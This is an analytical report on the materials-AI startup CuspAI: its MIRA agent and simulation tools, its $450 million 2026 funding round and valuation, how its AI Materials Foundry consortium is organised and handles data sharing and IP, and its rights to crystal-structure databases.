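ALCHEMI is Nvidia's collection of software for running chemistry simulations on its GPUs. It handles much of the computation outside the neural network, such as finding which atoms are neighbours, adding up electric forces across a repeating crystal, and keeping a batch of simulations at constant pressure.

Nvidia reports that faster neighbour-finding made potentials from the company Orbital run about 1.7 times as fast on large systems. On batches of small systems they ran about 33 times as fast, but that gain also relied on TorchSim, an open-source simulation program. CuspAI said in its July 2026 launch release that kUPS "is integrating" with ALCHEMI, but it gave no speed for the two together.

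ALCHEMI makes simulations faster but does not correct a potential's errors. Its routine for electric forces helps potentials that calculate charges explicitly, but UMA as published has no separate term for those forces.

CuspAI's competitors can use the same tools. Nvidia is also connecting ALCHEMI to TorchSim, which can simulate thousands of systems at once on one GPU, much as kUPS does. Meta's licence for UMA allows commercial use, with some restrictions on location and purpose. Any lasting advantage for CuspAI would have to come from its data, its generator or the way MIRA makes decisions.

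### Choosing what to make

After the simulations, MIRA has to choose a few candidates for the laboratory. According to the release, it "selects the most promising", but the highest predictions are also the most likely to be too high. If a million candidates were equally good and the predictions had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 electronvolts, the top-ranked candidate would look almost 0.5 electronvolts better than it is. Recalculating the shortlist with a more accurate method removes part of this overestimate. Such overestimates could be one reason why CuspAI's carbon-capture MOFs disappointed in the laboratory, though CuspAI has not explained that result.

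The rule CuspAI described in December 2025, which favours experiments that reduce uncertainty, can lead to a different choice. For example, the customer might need a capacity of 3.2 units, and MIRA might predict 3.0 for one MOF, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 2.8 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The first MOF would have about a 2% chance of meeting the target, and the second about 31%. Testing the second would also reduce the system's uncertainty more. But this approach only works if the uncertainties are realistic, and CuspAI has not published any test of them.

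The choice of property also matters, because Bui and colleagues found that binding strength alone does not show which MOF suits a process. Small pores with strong binding sites work best when a plant releases the gas by heating the material or applying a vacuum. Large pores work better when the plant captures the gas at high pressure and releases it by lowering the pressure. A search that ranks MOFs only by how tightly they hold the first few molecules would miss this difference.

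### Making it, and learning from the result

MIRA then designs a synthesis route that suits the equipment available in the network. Neither Coyne nor CuspAI explains how the software judges whether a candidate can be made. A low computed energy doesn't guarantee that it can, as the A-Lab's failures showed. CuspAI has given no success rate for MIRA's recipes or materials.

According to the release, MIRA chooses a laboratory by its capability, location and throughput; the release does not mention measurement quality. Laboratories can get quite different results for the same MOF. If one laboratory receives most of the amine-filled MOFs and another the rest, the software could treat a difference between laboratories as a difference between materials. Sending the same reference sample to every laboratory would reveal the problem.

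Finally, MIRA records the outcome and feeds it back into the model, which according to the release "sharpens its predictions with every cycle". More data does not always improve predictions. When Jaffrelot Inizan and colleagues added about 38,000 calculations on computer-generated MOFs to their training set, the resulting potentials became less accurate, so they left those calculations out. In another test, removing 1.7% of the training examples, all from simulations of copper MOFs in motion, raised the average error in the forces by about 25%. MIRA's predictions may therefore depend more on which results it learns from than on how many it collects.

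*MADE* (2026) provides benchmark environments for testing a full search cycle without a laboratory, in which a program chooses candidates, receives results and chooses again. No score for MIRA on such a test appears to be public.

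## June and July 2026: the $450 million round

When investors valued CuspAI at $2.6 billion in July 2026, they had no public benchmark of MIRA to go by, although CuspAI may have shown them unpublished results. The price was five times the valuation reported ten months earlier. CuspAI has announced three rounds:

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Leaders | Other investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
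| Seed, June 2024 | $30 million | Not disclosed | Hoxton Ventures | Basis Set Ventures, Lightspeed, LocalGlobe, Northzone, Touring Capital, Giant Ventures and others |
| Series A, September 2025 | At least $100 million | $520 million (reported) | NEA, Temasek | NVentures (Nvidia), Samsung Ventures, Hyundai Motor Group |
| Series B, July 2026 | $450 million | $2.6 billion | Kleiner Perkins, NEA | New: Bezos Expeditions, Glade Brook Capital Partners, Lux Capital, AMD Ventures, Tru Arrow Partners, StepStone, Sovereign AI, Invest-NL, John Doerr. Returning: Temasek, Basis Set Ventures, Giant Ventures, Touring Capital, Prosus, Phoenix Court, Northzone |

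The seed investors' names come from two company profiles, Sacra's *CuspAI* (2026) and one by InforCapital. The InforCapital profile identifies Hoxton as the lead investor but mislabels the round a Series A. The Series B investors' names come from Latham & Watkins, except that of Doerr, a veteran Kleiner Perkins investor, which comes from UKTN's *CuspAI raises £334m and launches AI Materials Foundry*.

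The $520 million valuation is less certain than the $2.6 billion one. In *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million*, Kahn (2025) attributed the $520 million figure to one person familiar with the deal, and CuspAI declined to comment.

Three governments now own part of CuspAI through investment funds: Singapore through Temasek, Britain through Sovereign AI and the Netherlands through Invest-NL. No Series B investor appears to have said publicly how much it invested.

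### Who led the round

On 17 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that CuspAI was raising about $400 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion. The investors had signed term sheets, which set out the price and main conditions but are mostly not binding, and the deal had not closed. According to TNW's June article on the report, Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's family office, was leading the round with Kleiner Perkins. When CuspAI confirmed the deal on 20 July, the round had grown to $450 million and its leaders were Kleiner Perkins and NEA. Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* credits Bezos Expeditions with "significant participation".

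The change in lead investors may be smaller than it looks. Two other summaries of the Financial Times report, Deutscher's *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (2026) and 智东西's *估值暴涨400%！AI材料独角兽融资27亿，贝索斯投了* (2026), named Bezos Expeditions and Kleiner Perkins as investors without saying that either was leading. The lead investors may have changed before the round closed, or TNW may have read more into the report than the other two did. Neither CuspAI nor the investors appear to have explained the discrepancy.

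The lead investors matter because they negotiate the price. Kleiner Perkins does not appear among the earlier backers, so it had good reason to want a low one. NEA also gained from a low price as a buyer, but a high one raised the value of the shares it already held from the Series A. Because a new investor also accepted the price, it is better evidence of the company's value than a price NEA had set alone. NEA had, however, watched the company from the inside for ten months and chose to buy more. In NEA's account of the deal, *From Algorithms to Atoms, Part II*, Tretikov, Chopin and colleagues (2026) call it "one of the highest-conviction follow-on investments we've made".

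Bezos is also co-chief executive of Prometheus, which is building AI for engineering design. 智东西 reported that people familiar with the CuspAI deal said he was investing personally and that the investment was unrelated to his job at Prometheus.

### What a fivefold rise is worth to a shareholder

CuspAI's valuation rose exactly fivefold, from $520 million to $2.6 billion. If the $2.6 billion is post-money, the shares themselves rose by less, because $450 million of it is cash that the new investors had just paid in. Sacra describes the $520 million as post-money too, so the fair comparison is with the value of the company before the new cash arrived:

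($2,600 million − $450 million) / $520 million ≈ 4.1

A shareholder who owned 10% of CuspAI just before the Series A and bought nothing afterwards would have been diluted to 8.1% by the new shares sold in that round, and to 6.7% by those sold in the Series B. The holding's value would still have risen from $42 million to about $174 million.

中财网 calls the $2.6 billion valuation post-money. If it instead excludes the new money, the company was worth $3.05 billion after the round, the new shares make up about 15% of it rather than 17%, and the share price rose a full fivefold. The June reports hint faintly at this, since the valuation stayed at $2.6 billion while the round grew by $50 million, but rounding could easily hide a change of that size.

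All these sums assume that CuspAI issued no other shares between the two rounds, which may be wrong.

### About $90 million that the announced rounds do not explain

The three rounds add up to $580 million. Tech.eu reports a total of more than $670 million. DoNews' *CuspAI完成4.5亿美元B轮融资* (2026) gives more than $650 million, but it is a machine-written brief that also places CuspAI's headquarters in the United States.

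The higher total probably comes from the Financial Times. According to 智东西's summary of the newspaper's June report, CuspAI had raised over $220 million before the Series B, and adding $450 million gives $670 million. But in September 2025, I amsterdam's *CuspAI raises $100 million to speed up climate-tech breakthroughs* (2025) gave the total as $130 million. About $90 million is therefore missing from the announcements, and there seems to be no public explanation.

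CuspAI may have kept raising money for the Series A after announcing it. *CuspAI confirms $100m+ raise from global heavyweights as Hyundai joins throng* (Quested, 2025) already described the round as "$100 million+". Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, was also an "existing" investor by July 2026, but neither Kahn nor Sacra names it among the backers of the seed round or the Series A. It may have invested between the announced rounds or been an unnamed early investor.

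The missing money also affects the return. If CuspAI sold $90 million of shares at the Series A price after that round, the company was worth $610 million before its share price rose, and the increase was about 3.5-fold rather than 4.1-fold.

British companies must report newly issued shares, and what buyers paid for them, to the public register at Companies House. Those filings could settle the question if the investors bought shares in the British company rather than a foreign parent.

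### What the money is for

CuspAI plans to expand in the United States, Asia-Pacific and Europe. TNW reports that it is opening an office in Singapore and adding staff in Cambridge, Amsterdam, Berlin, Tokyo and the US. According to Sovereign AI, CuspAI also plans to develop its AI platform, do more research and bring the technology into industrial use. Invest-NL (2026) wants its share of the funding to support the Amsterdam team, and says that keeping knowledge and talent connected to the Netherlands is an important part of the investment. CuspAI has not published a budget.

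The amount is large for a company that had about 30 employees in September 2025 and, according to Sacra, owns neither laboratories nor factories. Tretikov and colleagues count this "capex-light" model, which requires little spending on buildings and equipment, as a strength. CuspAI still pays for computing and for scientists who work closely with each customer.

If CuspAI grew to 200 people at $300,000 each a year, including overheads, its staff would cost $60 million a year, and $450 million would cover them for seven and a half years. Experts in Scott and colleagues' study estimated that it takes the same amount of time to get from the end of design to the first commercial product. Computing and laboratory bills would make the money run out sooner, perhaps much sooner. Still, the round could give CuspAI enough time to see whether some of its early candidates become products, an opportunity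 few materials startups get.

### What is known about revenue

No revenue figure for CuspAI appears to be public. NEA and Kleiner Perkins do not give one in their explanations of the investment, and neither does Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

According to Companies House's *Company Overview for CUSP AI LIMITED (15549537)*, the company's first accounts run only to 31 March 2025, before the Series A and most of its announced partnerships. Small companies in Britain are allowed to omit the profit and loss account from their filings, so the next accounts might not give revenue either.

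The only available growth figure is "20x contract value growth in 21 months", from a sig.ai company profile updated in April 2026. The profile has no named author, and no original source for the claim has been found. The multiple is hard to interpret without a starting value. It could mean that CuspAI's contracts grew from $50,000 to $1 million or from $1 million to $20 million, and the latter would be impressive for so young a company.

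The dates suggest a low base. If the 21 months ended in April 2026, they began in July 2024, a month after CuspAI came out of secrecy. If they ended earlier, they began even closer to the company's founding in March 2024, when it can hardly have had many contracts.

The profile does not define "contract value," which is different from revenue. A three-year contract can count in full on the day a customer signs it, although the customer pays over three years and some of the payment may depend on results.

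CuspAI charges for access to its platform and for custom searches, according to Sacra. It may later take a share of what a successful material earns, through licences or payments at agreed milestones. Edwards told Kahn that CuspAI also develops materials for its own projects, but that it decided early on to "be commercial and find partners with clear problems".

The press has named ASML, Meta and Hyundai as customers. How much they pay is unknown, and it is unclear whether Meta pays anything. The work that CuspAI and Meta have described is joint research. It began with a collaboration on carbon-capture materials, announced in 2024, and its main product is a free dataset.

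### The case for $2.6 billion

In *From Algorithms to Atoms*, NEA's argument for the Series A, Tretikov, Chopin and Schoen (2025) wrote that 49% of the structures proposed by MOFGEN, CuspAI's generator of metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), were valid, unique and new, against 10% for a Microsoft model and 16% for one from Meta. If Microsoft's model was MatterGen, the comparison favors MOFGEN, because MatterGen was not built for MOFs. A structure can also meet all three criteria and still be useless. Most of the MOFs that CuspAI generated for its 2025 work with Meta failed a stricter set of checks.

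By July 2026 the argument had shifted to customers and data. Tretikov and colleagues write that CuspAI has made significant progress with customers on materials that chemists have made and measured. This may be the most important statement in either post, but they don't identify any of these materials. Their one detailed example is the Kemira PFAS project, whose published results are computed designs. It is also the only project that Coyne, writing for Kleiner Perkins, describes.

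Doerr went further in a comment published by Tech.eu, saying CuspAI's platform was "already solving hard problems", from removing forever chemicals (PFAS) from drinking water to designing chip materials. No public evidence shows that CuspAI has removed PFAS from drinking water, and the company has not publicly named any candidate materials for chips.

A better defence of the price is that venture investors do not need a company to be likely to succeed, only to be worth enough if it does. The odds can be put in rough numbers. Suppose the investors want an average return of 20% a year over ten years. Money has to grow 6.2-fold to do that, so CuspAI would need to be worth about $16 billion on average across all the ways things could turn out. If it had a one in five chance of succeeding and was otherwise worth nothing, success would have to mean about $80 billion. (Later rounds would dilute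 the investors and push that figure higher.)

Fees for searches are unlikely to support a value like that. Kemira, for instance, has revenue of €2.8 billion, but only a small fraction of it could go to a software supplier. A share in the sales of the materials could be worth far more. A 5% royalty on materials with sales of $80 billion a year would bring in $4 billion. CuspAI's value therefore depends heavily on who owns the materials it designs, and the company has not published the terms of its contracts. eWeek advises companies considering such platforms to examine these terms, along with experimental success rates.

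The market for similar companies may also have helped. Kahn reported that Periodic Labs, a rival founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, had reached a valuation of $1 billion within months of starting. Investors who accept that valuation will find $2.6 billion for CuspAI easier to accept, though neither valuation is much evidence of whether the materials work.

### The doubts

Sacra sees three main risks. Customers spend years testing and scaling up a material after CuspAI designs it, which delays any income that depends on the material's success. Each project also needs its own scientists, so costs rise with the number of customers, as in consulting, and profit margins may never reach those of a software company. Finally, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and others keep releasing capable models and data that CuspAI's customers could use instead.

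The delay is the hardest of these for CuspAI to fix, because better software does little to shorten a durability test. The demand on scientists' time looks easier to reduce, since agents such as MIRA could take over some of the work.

CuspAI's own record is another reason for doubt. Edwards told Kahn in September 2025 that the company had already shown it could go from a customer's request to a new material meeting the specification within six months. He thought it might cut this to one or two months within two years. But a material can meet a specification and still be no better than those already on sale, as is the case with CuspAI's carbon-capture MOFs. Customers have little reason to switch to such a material, and the valuation depends on many of them eventually switching to something CuspAI designed.

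### Investors, partners and advisers who overlap

CuspAI made two appointments alongside the round. Abhi Talwalkar, a board member at the chip designer AMD and chair of the chip equipment maker Lam Research, joined CuspAI's advisory board. John Giannandrea, a former Apple and Google executive, is helping to set up what Reuters calls the company's "U.S. foundry operations". "Foundry" here refers to the AI Materials Foundry, not to a chip factory, the term's usual meaning in the semiconductor industry.

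Talwalkar's other posts are part of a wider pattern in which several companies have more than one connection to CuspAI. These companies are investors and also appear in the list of Foundry members in IT之家's *CuspAI推出“AI 材料工厂”计划，NVIDIA、Meta、三星均为创始成员* (2026).

| Company | Announced investment | Business with CuspAI | Connection through an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Series A | Foundry member; supplies computing | – |
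| Samsung | Series A | Foundry member | – |
| Hyundai Motor Group | Series A | Foundry member; research partner; reported customer | – |
| AMD | Series B | Foundry member | Talwalkar is a director |
| Lam Research | – | Foundry member | Talwalkar is chair |
| Meta | – | Foundry member; supplies UMA; reported customer | Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist |
| ASML | – | Reported customer | Martin van den Brink was its president and technology chief |

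Such overlaps are common in venture capital and have advantages. Samsung and Hyundai employ materials experts who can judge CuspAI's proposals better than most financial investors, and a company that owns part of CuspAI has more reason to share a difficult problem or laboratory time with it.

The shareholdings also make the partnerships weaker evidence of demand. A shareholder that signs a contract with CuspAI may want the material, or it may want to support its investment, and outsiders can't tell which. If CuspAI pays Nvidia for computing, some of the investors' money goes to a CuspAI shareholder, which can book it as a sale. Favourable comments from these companies deserve the same caution. In imec's copy of the launch release, a Hyundai executive praises the work with CuspAI but does not mention that Hyundai is a shareholder.

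The overlap probably had less influence on the price. Latham & Watkins's list of Series B investors includes none of the three industrial companies that invested in the Series A, and AMD is the only chip company on it. Kleiner Perkins and NEA, which negotiated the terms, make their money from the shares rather than from selling chips or buying materials. The overlap matters more for the undisclosed contract value, because CuspAI has not said how much of that value comes from its own shareholders.

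## 20 July 2026: how the AI Materials Foundry is organised

CuspAI runs the AI Materials Foundry and supplies MIRA, the software agent at its centre. The launch release, as carried by North American Clean Energy, lists 31 companies, 15 laboratories and three data partners. That makes 49 founding members, consistent with both CuspAI's "over 45" and the "more than 48" in the Bloomberg article carried by The Star. CuspAI has not published the terms they joined on.

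### Who joined

The table groups the companies by the business that seems most relevant to the Foundry. "Merck" is assumed to be the German company, which sells chip materials, not the American drugmaker.

| What they make or sell | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AMD, Kioxia, Nvidia, Samsung, VisionPower | 5 |
| Machines for making chips | Applied Materials, ASMPT, Hitachi High-Tech, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | 5 |
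| Materials for chips and screens | Fujifilm, JSR, Merck, Qnity, Resonac, Universal Display | 6 |
| Catalysts, chemicals and other industrial materials | 3M, Henkel, Johnson Matthey, Kemira, Mitsui Chemicals, Topsoe, Umicore | 7 |
| Solar cells | Caelux, Oxford PV | 2 |
| Vehicles and tyres | Goodyear, Hyundai | 2 |
| Software, telecoms and scientific instruments | LG CNS, Meta, Shimadzu, SoftBank | 4 |

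Just over half of the companies design or make chips, or supply the firms that make chips and screens. The suppliers outnumber the chipmakers by about two to one. AMD and Nvidia pay other companies to manufacture their chips. The list does not include TSMC, Intel, SK Hynix or Micron, nor does it include ASML, which the press has named as a CuspAI customer.

Having so many suppliers makes sense for this work. A new metal for chip wiring would probably reach the factory as a chemical from a company like Merck, and a machine from a company like Lam Research would deposit it. Samsung or Kioxia would then have to test it in a real chip. The Foundry has members at each of these steps.

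It also has direct rivals at most of them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell machines that deposit and etch thin films, Fujifilm and JSR sell the light-sensitive coatings used to print chip patterns, and Samsung and Kioxia make flash memory. Some members have opposing interests without being rivals. Johnson Matthey and Umicore sell ruthenium and iridium, the two metals CuspAI wants to help chipmakers use less of.

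Fourteen of the 15 laboratories are in Europe, and the other is A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. Seven of the European laboratories are in the Netherlands, where Max Welling is a professor and the state-backed investor Invest-NL is a CuspAI shareholder. The network will have hubs in the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific, according to IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026), but none of the laboratories is American. Edwards told Bloomberg that much of the new funding would support labs with Foundry partners in Cambridge, Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area lab could be shared with a company, since Applied Materials and Lam Research both have their headquarters there, but Edwards did not name a partner.

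### What each kind of member brings

CuspAI's website lists Nvidia and Meta as "core partners", separately from the other members. Nvidia is to provide the computing infrastructure. Neither company has disclosed how much computing this involves, or whether CuspAI and the other members pay for it. Meta contributes UMA, its model for simulating atoms. Meta had already released UMA openly, so companies can use it without joining the Foundry.

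The laboratories make and test the candidates. At the University of Cambridge, a team led by Shijing Sun is developing robotic equipment that makes materials, measures them and quickly checks whether they behave as predicted. Sun also has funding for a separate project with Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, which will use laboratory results to improve generative models. The university says the project is needed because researchers evaluate most such models only with computer simulations.

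The chip research centre imec offers experimental facilities and knowledge of computing. The Henry Royce Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for advanced materials, offers "expertise, facilities and networks", and expects to help create a "community of practice" in which researchers and companies exchange methods. Neither has announced how much laboratory time it will set aside.

Four members of the laboratory network are businesses: ATLANT 3D, Avantium, hte and VSParticle. ATLANT 3D specialises in making materials at the atomic scale, which could suit the thin films in chips. It is also planning an "AI-driven materials discovery foundry" with the National University of Singapore, a separate project from CuspAI's. A business like ATLANT 3D will presumably expect payment for its work, while a university group may accept data, equipment or the chance to publish.

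CuspAI mainly needs the other companies to provide problems to solve and knowledge of manufacturing. Manufacturing knowledge is especially valuable in chipmaking, where a new material has to suit the production process. Yu Cao, chief AI officer of Applied Materials, says his company contributes "deep expertise in semiconductor process technology". Oxford PV offers its expertise in solar materials. The data partners supply scientific articles and records of measured crystals.

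### How a project is meant to run

Once a member has defined the material it needs, MIRA finds candidates and sends them to a suitable laboratory. According to the release, each partner's data stays in a "private Foundry instance". CuspAI has not explained what that means technically. It could be a separate copy of the software on the member's own computers or a closed-off area on CuspAI's. In the release, CuspAI also promises to teach members how to deploy MIRA "within their existing R&D infrastructure", so at least some may run it in-house.

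Most projects will probably involve only a few of the 49 members. Nvidia's Geetika Gupta told Bloomberg that her company would most likely work on new materials in "three-way collaborations" with CuspAI and one other partner. She said Nvidia saw huge demand for materials in its markets, including energy storage and data-centre cooling.

Suppose a maker of deposition machines wants a metal to replace ruthenium in very thin wires. MIRA proposes 20 compounds and sends them to a laboratory that can make thin films. The laboratory deposits each compound, measures its resistance and returns the results. By then, the machine maker and CuspAI know the project's purpose and which compounds worked. The laboratory knows the compositions and the measurements, and its staff can probably guess the purpose.

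A private instance protects the files but can't control what the laboratory's staff remember. If a rival machine maker later sends compounds to the same laboratory, only a confidentiality agreement and the staff's discretion keep information from passing between the two projects. CuspAI could also send rivals' work to different laboratories, but its disclosed criteria for choosing a laboratory don't include rivalry between members.

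### What the members have committed to

The release does not mention a membership fee, minimum budget or length of membership. It identifies only one member, Kemira, as a customer, for a project that began before the Foundry existed. The only benefit it promises all members is that they will "get to learn about" the latest methods in AI for science.

CuspAI's website has statements from 22 members, including 16 of the 31 companies. None of them mentions a budget or a deadline. Only Hyundai, Kemira and Meta mention work they have already done with CuspAI, and Hyundai is also a shareholder.

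Mitsui Chemicals has described the most definite plans. Its chief technology officer, Toshihiko Omote, expects faster research and a higher success rate for new businesses, and wrote that the company was "committed to internalizing cutting-edge technologies". In its own announcement eight days after the launch, Mitsui Chemicals (2026) said it joined for access to AI technology, new business opportunities and relationships with other members. It did not announce any spending, data or staff that it would contribute.

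Other companies were more tentative. Resonac looks forward to "exploring how emerging AI capabilities can help", and Kioxia hopes the Foundry will open new possibilities in memory materials. Lam Research's statement is about AI and materials in general and doesn't mention CuspAI or the Foundry, even though Lam's chair advises CuspAI.

Tokyo Electron's statement attracted more attention because the company predicted that the Foundry "could disrupt the current business model in the industry". This was probably a compliment, since in the same sentence Tokyo Electron says it is pleased to have the chance to collaborate, but TNW took it as a sign that not every partner expects things to go smoothly. TNW makes a stronger point when it notes that some members, such as Nvidia, have joined similar coalitions before, since joining another is a small commitment for a company of Nvidia's size.

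CuspAI's job adverts suggest that it sees the network partly as a way to find customers. In its advert for a *Partnerships Manager* in Europe, the company wanted someone to design deals in which pilot projects turn into "long-term, premium contracts". It hoped that some would eventually become decade-long alliances worth millions of dollars. The member list could include both an organisation that has only attended a few webinars and one in the middle of a paid project.

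Nine days after the launch, CuspAI was evidently still working out how to run the network as a whole, although it may have signed detailed contracts with some members by then. In *Foundry Partnerships Manager* (2026), it was recruiting someone to build "scalable partner frameworks" and set up ways of working across the three regions. An undated CuspAI advert on the jobs site Built In London was for someone to develop "lab collaboration frameworks" and find more laboratories.

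### What members can share

In the release, CuspAI describes a "compounding intelligence loop", in which a breakthrough by one member can speed up discovery for others. It also promises confidentiality, which is in tension with that aim. Gupta said that companies treat much of this information as a "secret sauce", and this includes the very results MIRA could learn most from.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of the 31 companies runs 50 experiments. If CuspAI keeps everything separate, each company's model can learn from only that company's 50 results. If CuspAI pools everything, each model can learn from 1,550. Companies could also pool only the recipes that fail to produce the intended material. If 70% fail, as in the A-Lab's experiments, each model can learn from 1,100 results (its company's own 50 and 1,050 failures from the others), and no company has to reveal a success.

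Even a list of failed experiments can reveal what a company has been trying to make. Results from other companies also vary in usefulness. A tyre maker's data on failed rubber additives will do little to improve a model's predictions about memory chips. The most useful results usually come from a company's closest rivals, which have the strongest reasons to withhold them.

A shared model can also reveal one company's secrets to another, even if the companies never share data. Suppose one company discovers that a certain aluminium compound makes an excellent wire, and CuspAI uses the result to retrain a model that everyone uses. When a competitor asks for a wire material, the model may rank that compound, or a similar one, near the top. The competitor would then benefit from the discovery, and might even apply for a patent first.

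Broad corrections are safer. If 40 confidential measurements show that the software overestimates the stability of a whole class of oxides by about the same amount, CuspAI could correct that error for everyone without identifying any of the 40. Information about how to operate equipment, such as the temperature at which a common ingredient starts to evaporate, is unlikely to reveal much confidential information. Sharing these corrections and operating details would be a modest form of the loop that CuspAI describes.

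CuspAI has not disclosed which of its members' results it adds to its own data. According to the release, that data is "compounded by every validated experimental result returned through Foundry programmes". Taken literally, that includes results from members' private projects, unless "returned" covers only what a member has agreed to release. *Materials Knowledge Architect* (2026), a CuspAI job advert from August, lists "industrial collaborators" among the partners whose data the company wants to prepare for its models. The person hired would also record where each dataset came from, which CuspAI would need to know in order to respect different members' restrictions. But the advert does not show whether those collaborators are Foundry members or what they have allowed CuspAI to do with their data.

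More of the shared learning may come from the laboratories. In another job advert, CuspAI sought someone to arrange formal data-sharing with publishers, experimental laboratories and academic institutions, but did not mention industrial companies. Universities generally want to publish their results, so they have less to lose by sharing them.

### Who owns a new material

Three parties could have a claim to a material from a Foundry project: CuspAI, whose software proposed it; the laboratory that found a way to make it; and the company that defined the problem and perhaps paid for the work. CuspAI has not said how Foundry contracts divide the rights.

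In March 2025, Kahn reported that CuspAI's business model was to let commercial partners produce and test its materials while it kept part of the intellectual property, which would earn it licence fees and royalties. Welling hoped to build a portfolio of materials that would provide a steady income. In 2026, Sacra described shared intellectual property only as a possible later step. CuspAI may have changed its approach as it took on larger customers, or it may negotiate different terms with each customer.

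The choice matters to a chipmaker because, if CuspAI keeps the right to license a new wiring metal to others, the chipmaker could pay for the discovery and its rivals could then use it. If the chipmaker gets exclusive rights to every use, CuspAI cannot earn anything from the material's other uses. A common compromise is to divide the rights by use. For instance, the chipmaker might have exclusive rights to the metal in chips, while CuspAI keeps the rights to use it as a catalyst.

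A university group may want to publish a new compound quickly, but in Europe publishing before anyone files a patent application generally makes the compound unpatentable. The usual solution is to delay publication briefly, and the parties need to agree on the delay before the experiments begin.

### How imec handles the same problems

imec, one of the Foundry's own laboratories, has spent more than 30 years running research programmes for companies that compete with one another. Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2013), in *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems*, described its rules in detail. (Two of the five worked at imec, so their account may be a favourable one.) Since the early 1990s, 587 companies had taken part in at least one programme.

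Each programme covers one technology that is three to eight years from the market. Every company signs its own contract with imec, pays an entrance fee and then a yearly fee, and may send researchers to work at imec. The contract settles in advance who will own and use each kind of result:

| imec's label | How the result arises | Who owns it | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | imec's researchers produce it alone | imec | Partners, under a non-exclusive licence |
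| R1 | imec and one or more partners produce it together | imec and those partners | Other partners, under a licence limited to what their contracts cover |
| R1* | As R1, but a partner that helped produce it objects to sharing it with certain others | As R1 | Only the partners that the restriction does not exclude |
| R2 | One partner requests extra research and pays the full cost | That partner | Nobody, including imec |

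A programme on low-k materials, which insulate parts of a chip, shows how the R1* rule works. Several competing equipment makers took part, each with its own material. They all received the general findings about how low-k materials behave, but the performance results for each material went only to its owner. The Foundry could use the same rule for wiring metals. All the members on a project might learn that a type of compound tends to become disordered when heated, while the measurements on each compound would go only to the company that supplied it.

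According to *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model* (Ryckaert and Van den Broeck, 2008), imec's policy aims to prevent partners from blocking one another, secure partners' rights and let researchers publish. Thirty-four companies shared the work in imec's programme on stacking chips in three dimensions, which had produced 13 patent filings and 74 scientific papers when Leten and colleagues wrote about it. imec had begun its own experiments in 2005, three years before it launched the programme, so it had something to offer partners when negotiating contracts.

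These rules would not answer every question about an AI system. For its smaller imec.icon projects, imec's *FAQ about Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)* separates "background", which a partner already has, from "foreground", which the project produces. MIRA would be CuspAI's background, but a version that has learned from a member's experiments is harder to classify. The member could reasonably argue that the improvement is foreground and that members should have a say in who uses it, while CuspAI could argue that it has only updated its own software.

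imec also has an advantage in winning companies' trust. It is a public research institute that doesn't sell chips or chip materials, and Leten and colleagues think this makes companies more willing to discuss their plans openly. In CSIS's *Imec*, a Washington think tank recommends it as a model for American chip research. CuspAI doesn't sell chips either, but it told Kahn in 2025 that it also develops materials for its own projects, and four of the Foundry's companies own shares in it, directly or through their investment arms. A rival of Samsung would want to know whether that shareholding gives Samsung any access to other members' results.

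The two organisations also depend on different sources of income. imec earned only 1 to 2% of its revenue from licensing or selling technology and creating new companies, so it could give partners sole ownership of the R2 results they had paid for without losing much income. CuspAI's $2.6 billion valuation is much harder to justify if its customers keep all the rights to the materials it finds.

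## July 2026: the rights to train on crystal databases

In its launch release, carried by North American Clean Energy, CuspAI said it had secured "exclusive AI training rights" to the founding experimental records of materials science, including the Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). It has also licensed material from the academic publisher Wiley and from other publishers it did not name. The organisations that run the two databases both welcomed the Foundry, but neither used the word "exclusive" when doing so.

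### What the databases contain

The CSD covers organic and metal-organic crystals, from drug molecules to MOFs. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), a charity, has run it since 1965, and it holds over 1.4 million structures, according to CCDC's *The Comprehensive Repository*. The ICSD covers inorganic crystals such as metals, minerals and most semiconductors. FIZ Karlsruhe, a non-profit German institute, runs it and adds about 16,000 structures a year (FIZ Karlsruhe, 2025). The database passed 280,000 structures in 2023, so it probably now has well over 300,000. The CSD is the relevant database for CuspAI's searches for carbon-capture and PFAS materials, and the ICSD is the relevant one for most possible wiring metals.

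Nearly all the measured structures come from diffraction. A researcher places a crystal, often a fraction of a millimetre across, in a beam of X-rays. The atoms scatter the rays, and in most directions the scattered waves cancel out. They reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between neighbouring layers of atoms, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. In table salt, one set of layers is 0.282 nanometres apart, so X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, a common choice, reflect strongly from those layers at 15.8 degrees.

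The researcher works in the opposite direction, from the measured angles to the spacings, which give the size and shape of the unit cell. The brightness of each reflection depends on where the atoms are inside the cell. But a detector can't record how the waves line up, so the researcher can't calculate the positions directly from the brightness. Software starts with a trial arrangement and adjusts it until the calculated pattern matches the measured one.

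Hydrogen is hard to locate with X-rays because they scatter from electrons, and a hydrogen atom has only one. Researchers often assign its position by rule or leave it out, which is one source of the faulty MOF files that Jin and colleagues criticised. Neutrons locate hydrogen much better, but producing them takes a reactor or an accelerator.

Researchers usually deposit the finished structure when they submit a paper. According to CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use*, CCDC and FIZ Karlsruhe hold the file in trust until publication and then make it freely available. The file also goes into the CSD or the ICSD, where editors check it and add chemical and bibliographic details.

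### Why measured structures help

A measured structure, unlike a calculated one, is evidence that somebody made the compound. A generator trained on the CSD could learn which metal clusters and links chemists have managed to join. Measured structures also include effects that standard DFT calculations leave out, such as how a crystal expands as it warms. Many also record disorder, which made some of the A-Lab's results hard to interpret.

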